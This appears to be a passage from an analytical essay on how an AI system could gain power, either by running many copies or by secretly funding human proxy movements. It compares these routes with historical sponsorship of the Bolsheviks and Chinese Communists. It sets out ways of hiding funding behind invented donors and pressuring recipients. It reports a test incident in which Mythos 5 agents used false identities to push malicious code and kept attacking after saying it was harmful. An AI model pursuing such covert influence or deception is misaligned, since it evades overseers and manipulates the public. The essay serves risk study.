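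This is a strong reply, but it holds only if the owner notices in time and is willing to act. Mussolini attacked his party's policy in *Avanti!* itself before he lost the paper. Moscow went on supporting Chiang Kai-shek after the arrests he made in 1926 because it had no other army to back in southern China. A company that earns most of its income from one model would lose that income by switching it off, and might look for reasons to wait. A developer's resources are like a very large loan that the lender can recall at any time, at some cost to itself.

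### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems could defeat humanity even if each of them were no cleverer than a person. His argument starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. He assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10³⁰ calculations and that one copy would need 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used in training could then run copies for a total of

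10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years,

which is enough for about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky compared this with 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could do skilled work, earn money, rent more computers and so run more copies. Human allies, whether the AIs had deceived, threatened or honestly recruited them, could hold property for them. He was asking what would happen if the copies worked together against humans, and left the question of whether they would for later.

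One reader asked whether a developer that had spent its whole budget on training could afford to run the copies. Karnofsky answered that a system with such obvious value would attract at least as much money again. That is convincing, and his conclusion also has a large margin for error. If each copy needed a hundred times more computing power than he assumed, the developer could still run three million.

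Other readers doubted that the copies would cooperate, since even slightly different goals might set powerful systems against each other. They also suggested that humans would unite against an AI takeover more readily than they do in civil wars, because nearly everyone would lose. Karnofsky agreed that it is unclear whether the copies would cooperate, but thought that AIs built by very similar methods had a reasonable chance of sharing goals. The history of the four movements weakens the second objection, because their opponents had a common interest in stopping them but often fought each other instead.

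Keeping money would be harder than earning it. By default the income of 300 million copies would belong to whoever ran them, just as Claudius's takings belonged to Anthropic and Andon Labs. The copies would have to hide what they were doing or divert money to their allies, perhaps for years, without being caught through any of millions of transactions. Karnofsky thought they could, because computer security is poor and the servers would officially belong to humans. The early profits are also uncertain, since hundreds of millions of new workers with the same skills would drive down the price of their work.

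Project Vend offers a little evidence on how much the extra copies would add. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive, Seymour Cash, which was another copy of the same model, to stop it being so generous to customers. Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic concluded that the two shared many blind spots. Better prompts later fixed some of these, and newer models may have fewer, but copies of the same model are likely to share any flaws that remain.

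## An AI as the hidden sponsor of a human movement

An AI with money could secretly sponsor a human movement by paying organisers, writers or candidates whose success would help it, and hide behind an invented donor. German officials had a similar plan in 1917, when they looked for a donor to the Russian peace movement whose wealth would arouse no suspicion.

### The argument for human proxies

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could choose a human proxy, or more realistically several, and help them take over a country, since dictators have already seized whole societies. The argument came from a debate with a friend who thought there was "mostly an efficient market for power", in which people notice new ways of gaining influence and push back, so nobody can seize a society as a hacker seizes a computer. The author expects an AI to have quicker routes to power and uses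 this one only to show that a route exists.

The essay responds to the objection that even dictators depended on other people and could not do as they liked by pointing out that Stalin still got the atomic bomb. It argues that a ruler that powerful could order his subjects to build whatever the AI needed to manage without people, and that AI surveillance would make his officials easier to control. Another objection is that Lenin and Hitler were lucky. The essay replies that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opening, and that an AI could also wait, backing many proxies and giving more support to those who made progress.

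Germany's wartime record supports backing many movements at once, since one success made up for many failures. The idea that an AI could wait years for a movement to succeed is less convincing. The Bolsheviks needed about fourteen years to take power, while Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that OpenAI's model GPT-4o spent 641 days in ChatGPT between its release and its retirement. A model would have to stay in service about eight times as long to match the Bolsheviks' wait, unless it got a copy of itself out of its developer's control or passed its aims on to its successors.

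Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on AI risk, also expect an AI to use people. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), human helpers mainly do physical work that the AI cannot yet do. These helpers would not need to share a cause, know each other or win an election. Hiring them one job at a time would be cheaper and easier to hide than building a party, so an AI that could get what it needed this way would have little reason to build one as Lenin did.

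A reader of the essay asked what an AI would do with a country if it still needed people to run everything. Another reader answered that it would convince everyone it was safe, get robots built faster, and take over once the robots could replace human workers. On that view, the AI would need the human movement only until the robots were ready.

### What each sponsor could give

The table compares the German and Soviet governments with an AI that has escaped its developer and has to pay its own way.

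| | German or Soviet government | Escaped AI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Taxes and state reserves | What it can earn, raise or steal |
| Arms | Army stocks and captured weapons | None, unless people buy them |
| Safe territory | Transit, bases, a friendly border | None |
| Legal protection | Passports, embassies, asylum | Legal advice and lawyers' fees |
| Secrecy | Couriers and front companies, but officials who talk and files that survive | No officials, but computer logs and payment records |
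| Patience | Until the war or the policy changed | As long as a copy keeps running |
| Recipients at once | About a dozen German schemes | Possibly thousands |
| Advice | A few dozen experts on the spot | Constant, for every member |

The AI would be least able to provide the help that mattered most in the historical cases, such as safe passage and police tolerance. It would have to win over a government before it could secure these for the movement.

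An AI sponsor's main strength would be advice. The Soviet advisers in Canton were few and expensive, and most local party branches never met one. An AI could draft a leaflet for every branch and answer every organiser's questions at any hour, which is in-kind support that no government could have provided in the 1920s.

But the movement's rivals can buy advice from AI companies too. The secret sponsor would give the movement an advantage only if it gave better advice than those companies' models, or helped with things that commercial models refuse. One reader of the essay thought that cheap persuasion would spread power more evenly, because more people would compete for it. That could happen if everyone had equally good models, but not if one sponsor had a much better one.

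### Keeping control of the recipient

Governments often failed to make recipients keep their agreements. Chiang Kai-shek took Soviet rifles and then attacked the Communists in 1927, and the Bolsheviks cancelled their treaty with Germany as soon as it lost the war. A recipient has reason to obey while it values the next payment more than its freedom. As the recipient grows, the payment usually matters less. Moscow supplied nearly all of the Chinese Communists' income at first, but only a small part of the Italian Communists' income by the 1970s.

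Advice might keep its value for longer than money, because a large movement has more decisions to make than a small one. An AI that wrote the leader's speeches, kept the membership lists and ran the accounts would also be harder to replace than a sponsor who only gave cash. It would know more about the movement too, because it could read the movement's messages itself, whereas Stalin depended on Borodin's reports from China.

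Still, the Soviet advisers who planned Chiang's campaigns could not make him obey. A leader who controls an army and the electricity supply can shut down an AI adviser's computers or hire a different adviser, and a dictator who has removed his human rivals is unlikely to tolerate a hidden AI rival. Some followers would leave earlier and for better reasons, because they joined to support a cause and did not agree to serve a machine.

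The AI could threaten to cut off its help or reveal who had been paying. The threat to cut off help works only while the recipient still needs it. The recipient might not believe the threat to reveal the payments, because doing so would lead investigators toward the AI.

A sponsor may not need lasting control, though. Germany got its peace from the Bolsheviks without controlling them. If an AI wanted a movement to delay a law or keep a data centre open for a year, it would not matter if the movement later turned against the AI. The history of broken bargains is therefore less reassuring about short alliances than about long ones.

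### The risk of exposure

The consequences of exposure for recipients have ranged from embarrassment to death. They seem to depend less on the revelation itself than on the recipient's other support and who controls the police. Accusations of taking German money sent Lenin into hiding in July 1917, but his party, whose popularity was growing for unrelated reasons, recovered within three months. In April 1927 the warlord Zhang Zuolin, who controlled Peking and already wanted to destroy the Communists there, had his men raid the Soviet embassy compound. They seized papers about Soviet work in China and arrested Li Dazhao, who was sheltering in the compound. Zhang had him and 19 others hanged.

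A movement can take money without knowing who is paying. From the early 1950s the CIA funded the National Student Association, an American student organization, through charitable foundations. A few of the association's officers knew, but most members did not until the magazine *Ramparts* published the story in 1967. A congressman had named several of the foundations in 1964, which gave reporters a lead. An AI could hide its role even from a movement's officers by posing as a human donor who preferred to deal by email.

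Keeping its sponsorship secret would weaken the AI's control over the movement. Members who think their money comes from a retired engineer will listen to his opinions, but they will not do something strange or dangerous for him without asking why. The AI could choose whom to fund and attach ordinary conditions to a grant, as human donors do. To demand more, it would have to reveal more about itself or find people who did not care who was asking.

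Some payments are easier to trace now than they were in 1917. Banks must identify their customers, and many countries make parties report large donations. Cryptocurrency avoids the bank but often leaves a public record of every transfer. In 2022 American investigators recovered about 94,000 bitcoin, then worth 3.6 billion dollars, that a thief had stolen six years earlier and moved through thousands of transactions. Like the Bolsheviks' numbered banknotes, the stolen bitcoin could be traced. An AI that wanted to stay hidden might do best to give only advice, which leaves no payment to trace, though whoever owned the computers it ran on might still have records of its conversations.

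Backing more recipients also means more chances of discovery. Suppose an AI backs 100 proxies, and each has a 1 per cent chance of taking power and a separate 1 per cent chance of finding out who is paying and telling a newspaper. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one proxy wins is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

and the probability that at least one exposes the AI is the same. Exposure would probably come first, because a proxy can talk in its first week but may need years to win. The other 99 would then be at risk too if the AI had used the same wallets or invented donors for them. An AI could reduce this risk by keeping each recipient separate, but it would lose some of the benefit of coordinating them.

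### Fake identities in July 2026

Nobody has publicly documented an AI secretly sponsoring a political movement. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes the nearest recorded behaviour, an attempt to deceive people online. The institute was testing whether seven models could solve a cyber security puzzle on a simulated network. It had left internet access open and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. Nine of those 10 runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs overall.

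In the most serious run, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, had warned him that the code was harmful. Two of the agent's accounts then argued with Demir in public. Demir did not know the accounts belonged to an AI, and he began to doubt himself until he ran the code safely on his own and confirmed that it was harmful.

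The false identities therefore had some effect on a well-informed person, even though they failed. One agent came closer to organising a group when it left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same puzzle. Later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

In October the institute investigated why the model had kept going. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, restarted the task in a simulation just before the agent submitted its code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When they asked Mythos 5 directly, it increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 such additions. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples when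 they also added a section telling it not to.

Five of the six other models the institute tested this way also attacked frequently in situations where, when asked, they had said it would cause harm. Anthropic's own replays varied more between models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of them and three other models in 0 to 13 per cent. The results may differ because the institute resumed an attack that was already under way, while Anthropic measured whether a model would begin one. Both suggest that people who receive an AI's help could not learn much about its intentions by asking it.

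This was far from sponsoring a movement. The agent gave nobody money or help, and the episode lasted about four days. The agent was trying to finish a task people had set, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the puzzle look impossible to solve by permitted means. AISI also could not be sure when the agent had treated the people it was deceiving as real.

### People who campaign for an AI unpaid

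People have already campaigned for particular AI models without being paid. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company brought the old model back for subscribers. When it announced the model's final retirement, OpenAI (2026) explained that some users had needed more time to change their working habits and preferred the model's style. The campaign started again, and the #keep4o Community Press Release (2026) accused OpenAI of breaking its promises. OpenAI still retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

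Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. The count measures activity better than support, because one devoted user can write hundreds of posts. OpenAI said that only 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people, more than the Bolsheviks' membership in August 1917.

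The protesters had varied motives. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 posts, found signs of emotional attachment in about 27 per cent and practical dependence, such as a disrupted working routine, in about 13 per cent. Many protesters were customers complaining about a product, and there is no good evidence that GPT-4o organised them. But the campaign shows that an AI can gain defenders by being useful or pleasant, which would lower a sponsor's costs.

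*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports finding many Reddit users from April 2025 onward who believed they had "awakened" a personality in their chatbot. Most seemed to have started with GPT-4o. They set up websites and forums for these personas, published manifestos the chatbots had written, spread prompts meant to produce more personas, and campaigned for AI rights. The author thought the personas were leading their users into this work, while a commenter thought the users might simply be trying to help what they took to be suffering minds. The posts fit either explanation because they don't show who first suggested the work.

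Some of the personas' documents proposed replacing human civilisation. The author called these attempts "very silly". No one has documented a treasury, discipline or common plan in the groups, and the essay does not say how many users lost interest within a few months. An AI that wanted a movement would find volunteers there, but it would still need to organise them.

### When people secretly direct the AI

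A person can also use an AI to hide their own role. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is mainly about company executives, heads of state and military officers who use AI to seize power. One method is to give a system a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve the public or its owner while working for one person. If that system helped to design its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, eventually including systems that run military equipment.

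Human dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order, a limit the proxy essay also addresses. Forethought argues that sufficiently advanced AI could replace these people with systems that obey one leader. He would then not need to build or pay a movement, and strikes and mutinies would no longer threaten him. This assumes AI far more capable than today's, and institutions careless enough to let one person control it.

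In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the chief executive of an AI company has an AI that advises nearly every ambitious person in the country. It gives him and his allies better advice and quietly sabotages his rivals at important moments. The group's members put the chance that a chief executive becomes dictator, if humans avoid an AI takeover, at between 2 and 20 per cent. These are guesses, and the range is wide because there is little evidence to base them on.

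The executive in the scenario cannot inspect the AI's goals and has to trust that it is loyal to him. If he is wrong, he is the AI's proxy. AI Futures Project members point out that the two cases would look "basically identical from the outside". An investigator who found one company's AI secretly favouring a politician would have reason to stop it even before knowing whether the executive or the AI was the sponsor.
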